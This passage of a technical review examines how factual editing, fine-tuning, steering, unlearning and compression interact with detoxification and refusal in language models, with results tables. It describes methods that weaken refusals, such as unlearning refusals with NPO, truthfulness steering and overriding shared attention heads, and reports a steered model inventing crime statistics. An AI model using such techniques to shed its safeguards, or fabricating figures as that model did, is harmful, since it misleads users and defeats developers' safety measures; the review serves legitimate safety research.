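2. It searches for a value v\* that would make "Apple" the likely answer if the block produced it at that token.
3. It changes W so that k\* yields v\*, while disturbing the values of other keys as little as possible.

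The third step has an exact solution:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

The matrix C records which keys are common in ordinary text. If all directions are equally common, C drops out, and the value of any other key k changes by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k · k\*) / (k\* · k\*).

For example, suppose k\* is (1, 1) and the update changes its value from (1, 1) to (1, 3), a difference of (0, 2). The key (1, −1) has no overlap with k\*, so its value stays the same. The key (1, 0) overlaps by half, so its value shifts by half the difference, (0, 1).

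A single edit should therefore not affect detoxification unless the keys of provocative prompts overlap with the key of the edited fact. However, ROME estimates C from Wikipedia, where abuse is rare, so it probably protects the keys of abusive text less well than those of encyclopedic text. Side effects also add up when a developer makes many edits to one matrix. MEMIT uses the same idea but spreads the change over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

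### Many edits to one model

*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* inserts deliberately false statements from the CounterFact dataset into Llama-2 and Mistral models, one after another. It then tests general ability with MMLU and safety with TruthfulQA and ToxiGen. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after ROME edits.

| Edits | Llama-2-7B, MMLU | Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | Llama-2-7B, ToxiGen | Mistral-7B-Instruct, MMLU | Mistral-7B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | Mistral-7B-Instruct, ToxiGen |
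|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 25.2 | 42.8 | 53.5 | 39.2 | 49.0 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 24.1 | 42.8 | 53.1 | 38.7 | 47.4 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 26.4 | 45.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 27.3 | 49.8 | 18.8 | 28.3 | 52.5 |

The team concludes that even dozens of edits can compromise safety, but the evidence at 20 edits is weak. The largest change at that point was in the chat version of Llama-2, whose ToxiGen score fell from 51.8% to 48.7%, a difference of fewer than 30 questions. After 50 ROME edits, Mistral-7B-Instruct was clearly worse at TruthfulQA, but its MMLU score had fallen by about as much, which suggests general damage.

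The effect on safety depended heavily on the editing method. Fifty MEMIT edits lowered Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on each safety test by only about a point. With MEND, which uses a small trained network to work out the change to the weights, 1,000 edits to the Llama-2 chat model shifted its safety scores by about a point. An older method called KN ruined Llama-2 within ten edits.

These results are weak evidence about toxic writing, because the model here classifies ToxiGen statements as hateful or not, rather than continuing prompts. A detoxified model could get worse at this classification without its writing becoming more toxic.

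The team suspects that the unexpectedly higher scores after 100 edits come from disruption of the model's knowledge. The results support this, since several broken models scored exactly 43.33% or 56.67% on ToxiGen. These two scores add up to 100%, as expected if each model gave the same answer to every question. The base version of Mistral rose from 42.5% to 56.7% after 100 ROME edits, while its MMLU score fell to zero. The two tests can diverge because the team had the models write out their MMLU answers but scored ToxiGen by comparing the probabilities of the two options, so even a broken model always picks one. Unedited Llama-2-7B scored 42.8%, which is worse than always giving the more common answer. ToxiGen could easily miss a real loss because scores that low have little room to fall.

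The safety scores for PMET, a relative of MEMIT, are probably wrong for the base Llama-2 model. Up to 100 edits, they match ROME's almost exactly, including the jump at the end, although PMET left that model's MMLU score intact.

After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models produced only empty strings or random characters. Hazra and colleagues (2024) also studied how editing can affect a model's safety.

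### Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless text

A developer with thousands of facts to update may prefer to fine-tune the model. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, measured how this affects the text a model writes. They trained adapters for six small chat models on Dolly, a set of 15,000 instructions and answers from the company Databricks. Dolly covers tasks such as answering questions and summarising, and contains no intentionally toxic text.

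Each model then continued 2,400 prompts, most from RealToxicityPrompts and many chosen because they were severely toxic. The software always picked the most likely next word, and an open hate-speech classifier scored the continuations. The table gives the share classified as toxic. Microsoft has not released base versions of its Phi models.

| Model | Base version | Developer's chat version | Chat version after Dolly |
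|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | – | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | – | 3.9% | 6.4% |

Toxicity rose in five of the six models, while the sixth, Llama-2, showed no credible change. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B lost nearly 90% of the reduction in toxicity their developers had achieved, and Gemma-2B ended up more toxic than its base version.

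Hawkins and colleagues suggest two possible causes for the rise in toxicity. If the models had forgotten their safety training, each should return towards the toxicity of its own base version. If they had learned new behaviour from Dolly, they should all move towards a similar level. The figures fit the second explanation a little better. The chat versions ranged from 0.6% to 6.3% before the extra training and from 5.8% to 8.8% afterwards, and Gemma-2B, whose base version was the least toxic, finished with the highest rate. But four base models are too few to settle the question. Training the base versions on Dolly would also help by showing how toxic the data make a model that has no safety training to forget.

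Quantization may also have contributed, since the names of five of the six retrained models indicate that training started from 4-bit versions. But 4-bit quantization rarely increased toxicity in the compression studies, so it probably explains little of the rise.

The team also tested twelve versions that other developers had fine-tuned and published. Llama-3.1-8B's toxic output stayed at about 4% after training in German and rose to 5.5% in a Chinese version, though the overall differences were too small to be credible. A customer-support version of Gemma-2B had 2.4% toxic output, compared with 1.1% for the original, and one version of Phi-3-mini reached 10.0%. A version of Gemma-2-2B whose developer had deliberately suppressed refusals had only 0.8% toxic output, compared with 0.6% before, so removing refusals evidently does not necessarily make a model's wording more toxic.

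Fine-tuning on Dolly teaches a model how to respond to instructions, so these results are more about fine-tuning in general than about correcting facts. They still suggest that fine-tuning is more likely to weaken detoxification than a few targeted edits are. ROME computes its change for one key, whereas fine-tuning on thousands of examples can change how a model responds to almost any prompt.

### Three meanings of factuality

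Whether detoxification makes a model less factual depends on the meaning of "factual". Factual editing is meant to make a model store a corrected fact, such as the name of a new head of government. TruthfulQA measures whether a model avoids common misconceptions, such as those about the effects of knuckle cracking. A third aim is to stop a model from inventing answers, such as a birthplace for someone it has no information about.

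A model can avoid false statements without being able to give correct answers. For example, a model that refuses every question never repeats a misconception or invents anything, but it also can't tell anyone who the new head of government is. This matters for detoxification because some methods, such as DINM, cause needless refusals.

Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, sort false answers by their origin. The model may have failed to retrieve a correct fact it saw in training, learned a falsehood, repeated a fact out of context, or made something up without having seen anything relevant. The remedies differ. A factual edit can replace a falsehood, but nobody can add the answer to every question for which a model might invent one.

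### Detoxification and general knowledge

None of these studies inserted the same corrected facts into both a detoxified model and the original model to compare the results. The closest measurements are of knowledge the model already had. For example, TriviaQA scores fell by two to four points after a DINM edit.

Beniwal and colleagues report that detoxification harmed general knowledge in three multilingual models but not in a fourth. They measured how toxic the models' continuations of harmless sentences were and how well the models predicted such sentences, but did not ask the models factual questions. The table shows the range of changes across seven runs, each with training sentences in a different language. Each change is an average over the test languages.

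| Model | Toxicity before | Change in points | Perplexity before | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 10.5% | +1.2 to +13.2 | 35.0 | −11.0 to +88.0 |
| Aya 23 8B | 12.4% | −1.5 to +12.5 | 26.5 | −2.6 to +33.7 |
| BLOOM 7B | 10.4% | 0.0 to +12.2 | 78.0 | −74.3 to +37.6 |
| mT5-large | 9.9% | −4.0 to −2.9 | 69.8 | +16.1 to +42.1 |

The two measures contradict each other. Perplexity rose for mT5-large, the supposedly unharmed model, whichever language it was trained on. It fell in six of the seven runs for BLOOM, which had supposedly lost knowledge. Neither measure tests whether a model can still answer factual questions correctly, such as what the capital of Peru is.

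After training meant to detoxify them, three of the models usually responded to harmless sentences with more toxic text than before. The training sentences were polite versions of toxic ones, so they may have kept the quarrelsome subjects of the originals. Wang, Ping and colleagues saw a similar but smaller effect when they trained a model on non-toxic online comments.

### When truthfulness weakens refusal

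Attempts to make a model more truthful can also make it less safe. Mahmoud and colleagues applied two existing truthfulness methods, ITI and TruthX, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ITI steers attention heads associated with true answers, while TruthX shifts activations in a direction learned from true and false text. Both methods raised the model's TruthfulQA score but also made it comply with more harmful requests.

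To study the effect more closely, the team trained a very small adapter on wrong answers to TruthfulQA questions. The adapter gave them a single direction that leads towards false answers, and they steered the model the opposite way. The last two columns show how often the model complied with harmful requests from two test sets.

| Strength of steering | TruthfulQA | AdvBench | StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|
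| 0 | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Mild steering did little harm, but nearly all the improvement in truthfulness came at strengths that broke the model's refusals. Strong steering in any direction might break refusals, so steering in a random direction at the same strength would be a useful control. The model's TruthfulQA score kept rising, though, so the steering can't simply have damaged the model overall.

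The paper presents one of the steered model's answers as an example of improved truthfulness. When asked a loaded question about race and crime, the original model refuses to answer, while the steered model lists crime rates for six groups and attributes them to the FBI. All six rates end in 44.6 or 44.9, so the model almost certainly made them up, and a refusal would have been more truthful. Steering can evidently improve a model's score on misconceptions without stopping it from inventing facts.

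Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the cause in the attention heads. They switched off one head at a time and measured how much the log-probabilities of a wrong and a right answer fell:

C = (fall for the wrong answer) − (fall for the right answer).

If switching off a head lowers the log-probability of the wrong answer by 0.5 and that of the right answer by 0.1, C is the difference, 0.4, and the head favours the wrong answer. The team repeated the procedure with refusals and harmful answers to find the heads that support refusal. Some heads appeared in both groups, and steering towards truthfulness weakened the refusal heads. Overriding the activations of 20 shared heads in the original model made it comply with many more harmful requests.

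That experiment shows that the shared heads matter for refusal. It is weaker evidence that they explain the whole trade-off, since steering also changes other parts of the network. The overlap is also hard to interpret without the sizes of the two groups. For example, two random groups of 150 heads, out of the model's 1,024, would share about 22.

The proposed remedy protects refusal during fine-tuning. A sparse autoencoder separates the shared heads' activations into features, and the team keeps those linked to refusal but not to false answers. At each training step, the software removes the part of the update g that lies in the space S spanned by the refusal features:

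g_new = g − (projection of g onto S).

ProFS uses the same operation to delete toxic directions from a model, whereas here it prevents training from altering the directions that support refusal.

After ordinary adapter training on common-sense questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 2.9% of AdvBench requests, up from 0.8%. With the protection, it complied with 0.6%, and its score on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 34.8% to 36.5%. When the training data also included one harmful example for every ten ordinary ones, compliance was 55.2% with ordinary adapter training and 4.0% with the protection. The protected version also used 200 additional harmful prompts, which may account for part of its advantage.

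This remedy could let developers protect refusal when they later teach a model something new. But the team tested it in ordinary fine-tuning, not in the truthfulness steering that had exposed the trade-off, so it's unclear whether a model can have the large gains in the table without losing refusal. The tests measured compliance, so they don't show whether more truthful models use more toxic language.

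### Steering truthfulness and toxicity together

A developer can also treat both properties at once, as Hu and colleagues did when they subtracted toxicity and untruthfulness from one model with Ext-Sub. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, do it by steering. Their method, MAT-Steer, learns separate vectors for truthfulness, toxicity and bias, and adds them to the activations a of each token:

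a_new = a + G₁(a) θ₁ + G₂(a) θ₂ + G₃(a) θ₃.

Each θ is a steering vector, and each G is a gate between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the vector acts on a given token. Training favors gates that stay near 0 on already acceptable text and vectors that point in unrelated directions. After steering, the software rescales the activations to their original length, so only their direction changes.

MAT-Steer raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 49.9% to 61.9% on TruthfulQA, from 48.1% to 57.6% on ToxiGen and from 51.8% to 60.3% on the bias test BBQ. The other nine methods in the comparison also improved all three scores (DPO reached 56.1%, 55.9% and 57.5%), so there was no visible trade-off on these tests for MAT-Steer to overcome. All three tests are multiple-choice, and none measures whether the model refuses harmful requests, which is where Mahmoud and colleagues found the damage.

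Nguyen and colleagues also ran 100 toxic and 100 neutral texts through the steered model. The toxicity gate averaged 0.61 on the toxic texts and 0.08 on the neutral ones, while the gates for the other two properties averaged 0.14 and 0.12. Steering turned 86% of the toxic samples neutral. The gates evidently apply toxicity steering mainly when the text is toxic. But training pushed the vectors apart, so these results don't show that the model itself handles truthfulness and toxicity in separate components.

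Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found that steering for the same three properties can easily backfire. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount in some direction u, so it can push a text that is already truthful too far. Their alternative moves every text to the same target t along that direction:

x_new = x + (t − x · u) u.

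If two texts start at 0.2 and 0.9 and the target is 1, adding a fixed 1 takes them to 1.2 and 1.9, while the new rule takes both to 1. The team tested the new rule on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the tests included multiple-choice questions.

| Steering | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.0% | 89.0% | 59.5% |
| Fixed amount | 43.5% | 47.0% | 48.0% |
| Fixed amount, adjusted to each vector's useful range | 54.0% | 81.0% | 59.0% |
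| Moved to a target | 84.0% | 96.0% | 72.0% |
| Moved to a target, with directions made independent | 78.5% | 95.0% | 69.5% |

Overshooting seems to have caused more problems than conflict between the properties did. Moving texts to a target improved all three scores, and then making the directions independent of one another lowered the scores slightly. These scores cannot be compared with MAT-Steer's, because the unsteered models differ so much and Ogasawara and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier data split.

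Independent directions do stop the result from depending on the order of steering. Suppose two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8 and a text starts at 0 on both. Moving it to 1 on the first also takes it to 0.8 on the second. Moving it from there to −1 on the second takes it to −0.44 on the first, which more than undoes the first step. Ogasawara and colleagues saw this with two closely related traits, a desire for power and a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. When they steered power first, its score varied about eleven times as much with the strength of the other trait as when they steered it second. Making the directions independent removed the effect of order but left power more sensitive to the other trait than steering it second had.

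## Measurements before and after unlearning

A factual update replaces something a model states, while unlearning tries to remove it without replacing it. Developers often use the same algorithms for unlearning and detoxification, with different training text, so unlearning could easily disturb what detoxification changed. No published study appears to have scored a detoxified model's toxicity before and after it unlearned something unrelated, such as virology. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that removed toxicity and hazardous knowledge from separate copies of a model, and from measurements of refusal.

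### Three ways to make a model forget

Unlearning starts from a forget set, which contains examples of what the model should lose. Most methods also use a retain set, with examples of what it should keep.

*Gradient ascent* uses only the forget set. Ordinary training lowers the loss L = −log P(text), and gradient ascent raises it:

θ_new = θ + η ∇L_forget,

where θ stands for the weights and η for the learning rate. The loss has no upper limit, and the push gets stronger as the text becomes less likely. For a token with probability p, the push on its raw score is proportional to 1 − p, so it is 0.1 when the model gives the token 90% and 0.99 when it gives it 1%. Nothing stops the training before it damages the rest of the model, as happened when Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 backwards on toxic comments.

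*Gradient difference* adds an ordinary training term for the retain set. It minimises

L = λ L_retain − L_forget,

where λ sets the balance. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, also describe a variant that keeps the model's word probabilities on retained text close to the original ones. Another way to prevent runaway training is negative preference optimization (NPO), whose push fades as the text becomes less likely. If r is the text's current probability divided by its original one, NPO multiplies the gradient-ascent push by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, this factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as before.

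*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on activations. It picks a layer and a random direction u, and trains the model to minimise

L = ‖h − c u‖² on forget text + α ‖h − h_original‖² on retain text.

h is the layer's activations at each token, c is the length of the random target, and α is the weight on retention. When the unwanted topic comes up, later layers receive something close to noise. Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that this noise accounts for much of RMU's effect, in which case much of the knowledge may still be in the weights. RMU's effect also depends heavily on the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that RMU strongly changed how Zephyr-7B processed the forget set but had practically no effect on Qwen3-32B.

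### Forgetting a behaviour and forgetting knowledge

Researchers test whether a model has unlearned a behaviour, such as writing insults, by sampling its text and scoring it. To test whether it has lost knowledge, such as what a slur means or how a pathogen spreads, they ask it questions and check whether its accuracy has fallen to the level of guessing.

Detoxification uses the same unlearning algorithms as the removal of knowledge or skills. *WAGLE* (2024) applies one method to both toxicity and hazardous knowledge. For detoxification, the forget set is 200 bad answers from a safety data set and the retain set is ordinary web text. For hazardous knowledge, the forget set is text about biology and cybersecurity and the retain set is unrelated text. *Reveal and Release* (2025) likewise applies one procedure to toxicity, coding ability and the ability to identify names in text.

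Researchers sometimes say they removed knowledge when they measured only behaviour. *DualOptim+* (2026) treats safety training as a specialised form of unlearning that eliminates "unsafe knowledge", but its main safety measure is the share of answers that a classifier accepts as safe. This measure would count a refusal to explain how to build a bomb as safe even if the model still knew how.

Even a very large change on the forget set can reflect a change in behaviour rather than a loss of knowledge. In the TRIAGE tests, NPO, a variant of it and DPO multiplied perplexity on the forget set by between 10²⁶ and 10³⁹. A model that gave equal probability to each of 130,000 tokens would have a perplexity of only 130,000. These models must therefore be making confident wrong predictions when the topic appears.

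The two aims differ most clearly in what forgetting achieves. A model that has forgotten how a pathogen spreads can't explain it, but one that has forgotten what a slur means can still write it, for example by copying it from the user's message, and can no longer warn the user that it is offensive. Goyal and colleagues wanted detoxified models to keep this kind of knowledge for the same reason.

Sepahvand and colleagues found that the detoxification method REPO raised GPT-2 Small's perplexity on toxic continuations from 18.1 to 70.8, while barely changing its perplexity on non-toxic ones. This fits their aim of erasing toxic information, but perplexity doesn't measure whether a model could still recognise or explain abuse.

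### Removing toxicity and hazardous knowledge from separate copies

Kadhe, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Split, Unlearn, Merge*, tried both kinds of forgetting on Zephyr-7B, a chat model. Their framework, SPUNGE, can use any unlearning method and has three steps:

1. It splits the forget set into parts. For toxicity, these were statements about Mexicans, women, Muslims, LGBTQ people and people with physical disabilities. For hazardous knowledge, they were biology and cybersecurity.
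2. It runs the unlearning method on each part separately, starting from the same original model each time.
3. It merges the resulting models. For each model, it keeps only the largest weight changes. For each weight, it then finds whether the increases or the decreases are larger in total, and averages only the changes in that direction.

If three models change a weight by +0.03, +0.01 and −0.02, the increases total more than the decrease, so the merged change is the average of the two increases, +0.02.

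The toxicity column in the table shows the share of ToxiGen prompts that led to a toxic continuation. The other two columns show accuracy on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous science. The toxicity and WMDP figures come from separate experiments, and no model unlearned both toxicity and hazardous knowledge.

| Treatment of Zephyr-7B | Toxic continuations | Biosecurity accuracy | Cybersecurity accuracy |
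|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.48% | 63.55% | 43.63% |
| RMU | 14.61% | 31.26% | 27.62% |
| RMU with SPUNGE | 9.89% | 27.57% | 26.47% |
| Weight subtraction | 5.65% | – | – |
| Weight subtraction with SPUNGE | 3.88% | – | – |

Splitting and merging helped in every case, but some of the gain may come from training several models instead of one. Unlearning mostly preserved general ability. After toxicity unlearning, average accuracy on ten benchmarks stayed within 0.3 points of the original. After hazardous-knowledge unlearning, MMLU accuracy fell from 58.15% to 56.48% with RMU alone and to 55.83% with RMU and SPUNGE together.

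The two methods suit different tasks. Weight subtraction reduced toxicity far more than RMU, but in preliminary tests it could not remove hazardous knowledge without harming general performance. RMU brought WMDP accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing but was mediocre at detoxification. Kadhe and colleagues failed to find good RMU settings for detoxifying LLaMA2-7B, whereas weight subtraction cut that model's toxic continuations from 15.95% to 4.26%.

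Sepahvand and colleagues also found RMU weak against toxicity. It lowered GPT-2 medium's average score on provocative prompts from 0.513 to 0.363, while DPO lowered it to 0.224. One possible reason is that a harmless prompt contains nothing to trigger RMU's noise, so the noise begins only after the model has written some toxic text. When a question is about a virus, the topic is in the prompt, so the noise can begin before the model answers.

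The reduction was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples raised Gemma-2B's toxicity from 0.356 after RMU to 0.579, above its original 0.486. In GPT-2 medium, removing one direction from each layer's activations brought toxicity back to 0.525 without retraining.

SPUNGE suggests a way to avoid choosing an order. A developer could detoxify one copy of a model with weight subtraction, remove hazardous knowledge from another with RMU, and merge the two. It is unclear whether both effects would survive the merge, because Kadhe and colleagues merged only models that had unlearned the same broad kind of content.

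### Dangerous requests after RMU

*SoSBENCH* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to people who ask for help with something dangerous, which multiple-choice questions don't show. Its 3,000 requests cover six sciences and use substances and concepts that regulators class as hazardous. Jiang, Ma and colleagues ran two chat models with and without RMU, and another language model judged whether each answer broke a safety policy. The table shows the share of answers that did. The column for the other five subjects is an average calculated from the published figures.

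| Model | Biology | Other five subjects | All six | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 93.0% | 89.8% | 90.3% | 58.1% |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 87.0% | 90.2% | 89.6% | 57.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 79.2% | 80.8% | 80.6% | 68.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B after RMU | 57.2% | 81.5% | 77.5% | 67.1% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to worse performance in biology. Zephyr's overall improvement of 0.7 points could be chance, but Mixtral's 22-point drop in biology is too large to be. They say the removed material also covered chemistry, yet chemistry violations rose by 2.8 points for Zephyr and fell by only 1.2 for Mixtral.

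Violations in the other subjects hardly changed, so there is little sign that RMU damaged the models' refusals, but this is a poor test for such damage. Zephyr already gave harmful answers to nine in ten requests, so its refusal rate could not fall much further. The judge also had to label every acceptable answer as some form of refusal, so the scores don't distinguish real refusals from text that RMU had scrambled.

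### When a model unlearns its refusals

*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how unlearning in one area affects toxicity in another. The researchers used unlearning to remove a model's refusals rather than its knowledge. For instance, a medical chatbot may need to answer questions that a general assistant declines, and unlearning could make it comply only in that area.

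The team collected two chat models' refusals of cybersecurity prompts and used NPO to make those refusals less likely. In a separate run, they did the same with general safety prompts. They then measured refusal in seven areas, including toxic ToxiGen prompts about women. The table shows refusal rates in four of these areas.

| Model | Refusals unlearned | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity |
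|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 67.0% | 94.0% | 96.5% | 100% |
| | Cybersecurity | 6.0% | 64.0% | 94.5% | 99.0% |
| | Safety | 10.0% | 36.6% | 39.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 93.0% | 98.0% | 100% | 100% |
| | Cybersecurity | 10.0% | 91.0% | 94.5% | 100% |
| | Safety | 13.0% | 18.3% | 62.0% | 71.0% |

Refusal of toxic prompts barely changed after cybersecurity unlearning. Safety unlearning lowered it by 29 points in Qwen but only 3.5 in Mistral. The Qwen safety run trained all the weights, while the other three runs trained adapters, so part of the difference may come from how much of the model changed.

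The spread also occurs without unlearning. When the team instead fine-tuned Qwen to comply with the safety prompts, its refusal of toxic prompts fell further, to 62%.

MMLU scores fell by at most 1.1 points in the four unlearning runs in the table, so they did not reflect the damage from unlearning. The drop was small partly because the team kept only versions of the model that had lost less than 3% on a sample of MMLU subjects.

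Mushtaq and colleagues looked for a cause in the activations of the original Mistral model. The direction for cybersecurity prompts was most similar to the activations for safety prompts, and the safety direction overlapped with every other area. Damage from unlearning spread in roughly the same pattern. This evidence is suggestive at best because there were only two directions to compare, but a developer could check the overlap before unlearning anything.

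Adding refusals from the other areas as a retain set had uneven benefits. After safety unlearning, Mistral's refusal rate on cybersecurity prompts was 69.5% with the retain set, compared with 10% without it. Qwen's refusal rate on toxic prompts rose from 71% to 83%, but Mistral's fell slightly further, to 94%.

### Does removing knowledge weaken safety training?

Barez and colleagues argue that unlearning can interfere with other safety measures. They give several reasons, and the case for each is different.

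Their first reason is that a model may need dangerous knowledge to recognise danger. Some SoSBENCH requests refer to explosives by chemical formula, such as C₇H₅N₃O₆ for TNT. A model that no longer knew what the formula meant could miss the risk, though it would also struggle to give useful instructions unless the user supplied the missing facts. The same reasoning applies to toxicity if the model unlearns slurs, because it must recognise an insult to avoid or refuse it. It is hard to see why forgetting virology would make a model worse at recognising insults.

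A second reason is that capabilities are entangled, so removing one may disturb others. *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning* (2025) gives some support for this, finding that the feed-forward blocks in Llama2-7B-Chat mattered most for both safety and usefulness. Lee and colleagues found GPT-2's toxic vectors in the same kind of block. But two functions can share a block without depending on the same weights. In the TRIAGE tests, NPO and DPO changed the benchmark's measure by 10% to 21% on the forget set and by less than 0.1% on retained text. Another method damaged everything in two Llama models. Entanglement therefore seems to depend heavily on the unlearning method.

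Barez and colleagues also warn that losses accumulate, because each unlearning request is applied to a model that earlier requests have already degraded. They suggest that repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining could make a model resist later changes. Accumulated damage is plausible, since long series of factual edits damaged Llama-2 and Mistral. The review contains no measurements of its own for either claim.

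### Dual-constrained erasure

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, try to erase harmful content without losing general ability or merely hiding the content. They blame "shallow alignment", in which training leaves the weights that produce harmful text alone and recruits other weights to suppress it. Their method, FDCU, limits each weight's update with two factors:

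update = 1/(1 + αf) × 1/(1 + βh) × ∇L_forget.

The first factor, f, protects general ability. It is high if changing the weight would strongly affect the model's predictions on harmless text. The second factor, h, is meant to prevent suppression. It is 0 if the weight multiplied by the gradient of the harmful text's log-probability is positive, which means the weight helps to produce that text. Otherwise, h is 1.

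The team set α to 50 and β to 20. A weight with f = 0.02 gets half its normal update if it helps produce harmful text, and half of 1/21 of its normal update, or about 2%, if it doesn't. The paper describes the rule for weights that don't help as a strict prohibition, but with these settings it greatly reduces their updates without blocking them.

Li and colleagues tested for harmful answers using requests combined with jailbreaks, phrases that trick a model into complying. They then retrained each model and tested it again. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CKU is the method from *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, and CIR is a 2025 method that filters out what harmful and ordinary text have in common before computing each update.

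| Treatment | Refusal | Refusal after retraining | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 70.7% | 66.6% | 10.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 86.9% | 78.6% | 63.4% | 17.8 |
| CKU | 93.5% | 80.3% | 65.7% | 14.7 |
| CIR | 93.0% | 91.5% | 65.5% | 10.9 |
| FDCU | 93.9% | 91.7% | 65.8% | 10.7 |

FDCU did better than the other unlearning methods in every column, but its lead over CIR is tiny, and on Qwen2.5-3B CIR refused slightly more often after retraining. In the first row, the untreated Llama model lost 8.9 points after retraining and the gradient-ascent model lost 8.3, so the benefit of gradient ascent did not shrink. On Qwen2.5-3B, that benefit fell from 16.7 points to 2.9.

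The best evidence for the suppression theory comes from removing the second factor on Qwen2.5-3B. Removing it barely changed the refusal rate right after unlearning, from 91.0% to 90.5%, but lowered the rate after retraining from 88.6% to 81.2%. Evidently, the second factor blocks something that makes unlearning look successful but does not survive retraining.

FDCU also worked for unlearning hazardous knowledge. Llama's accuracy on the biosecurity questions was 31.9% after unlearning and 32.5% after retraining on a fifth of the forget set. With gradient ascent, accuracy rose from 37.6% after unlearning to 52.4% after retraining.

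The refusal figures need some caution because the team counted any output containing refusal words as a refusal. In the paper's example of a success, a user requests a story that romanticises suicide, and the retrained model responds with a confusing question about whether the user is willing to go on writing AI responses. This response contains no harmful story, but it is not a clear refusal.

None of these tests scored toxic wording, and FDCU would not automatically protect earlier detoxification. Its first factor protects only the weights that matter for the harmless text in the retain set. If that set contains no provocative prompts, the weights that keep a detoxified model's output non-toxic may look unimportant. A developer could add such prompts, paired with the detoxified model's own non-toxic continuations, much as Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals from other areas.

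## Experiments that apply two updates in both orders

Measuring a model before and after an update can show that detoxification weakened, but not whether making the update first would have avoided the loss. For example, *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) reports that an existing pruning method raised the toxicity of Llama-2-7B-Chat from about 0.0075 to 0.044 at a pruning ratio of 0.2. Pruning may have removed weights that the chat training had adjusted, in which case pruning the base model before the chat training should work better. Alternatively, a smaller network may be unable to hold everything the training teaches, and both orders would do equally badly. Running both orders can distinguish between these explanations.

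Order matters because the second update acts on weights that the first has already changed. Suppose quantization rounds weights to the nearest 0.1 and a factual edit adds 0.04 to a weight of 0.23. Editing first gives 0.27, which rounds to 0.3. Rounding first gives 0.2, which the edit raises to 0.24. If the developer then rounds again to save memory, the weight returns to 0.2, which erases the edit.

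Training depends on order too. Take one small training step on text A and one on text B, with learning rate η. If g_A and g_B are the two gradients at the starting weights, and H_A and H_B describe how each gradient changes as the weights move, the two orders give weights that differ by about

θ_AB − θ_BA ≈ η² (H_B g_A − H_A g_B).

The difference between the two orders is zero if neither step changes the other's gradient. *Commutator Memory* (2026) used a prediction of this kind to identify the order in which each of two models had seen the texts. It was right in 66 of 72 comparisons across four models with 1 to 8 billion weights. The main test used a single step on each text, whereas real updates take many steps.

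### Two measures of composability

Kolbeinsson and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind, mainly on Llama-3-8B. They combined three ways of editing facts (MEMIT, LoRA adapters and fine-tuning of selected layers), four compression methods (SparseGPT and Wanda for pruning, GPTQ and AWQ for quantization) and three unlearning methods (gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU). They had 417 combinations in total, counting different compression levels and both orders.

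They propose two measures. Let κ be the success of one update on a scale from 0 to 1, and let κ₁ and κ₂ be its values in the two orders. Then

order-free error = 1 − max(κ₁, κ₂)

order sensitivity = |κ₁ − κ₂|.

The formula for order-free error given here uses a maximum, but the published version has a minimum. The paper's text and results show that the maximum is correct. The text describes the area above the maximum of two curves and calls the measure a best case. In the results, fine-tuning edits had a success score of 0.79 when 4-bit GPTQ followed them and 0.44 when GPTQ came first. The paper reports an order-free error of 0.21, which is 1 − 0.79; the minimum would give 0.56. The order sensitivity is 0.35 when calculated from these rounded scores and 0.36 in the paper.

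Order-free error therefore reflects only the better order, and it can be low even when the other order gives a very poor result. Subtracting both measures from 1 gives the success in the worse order, which is about 0.43 here.

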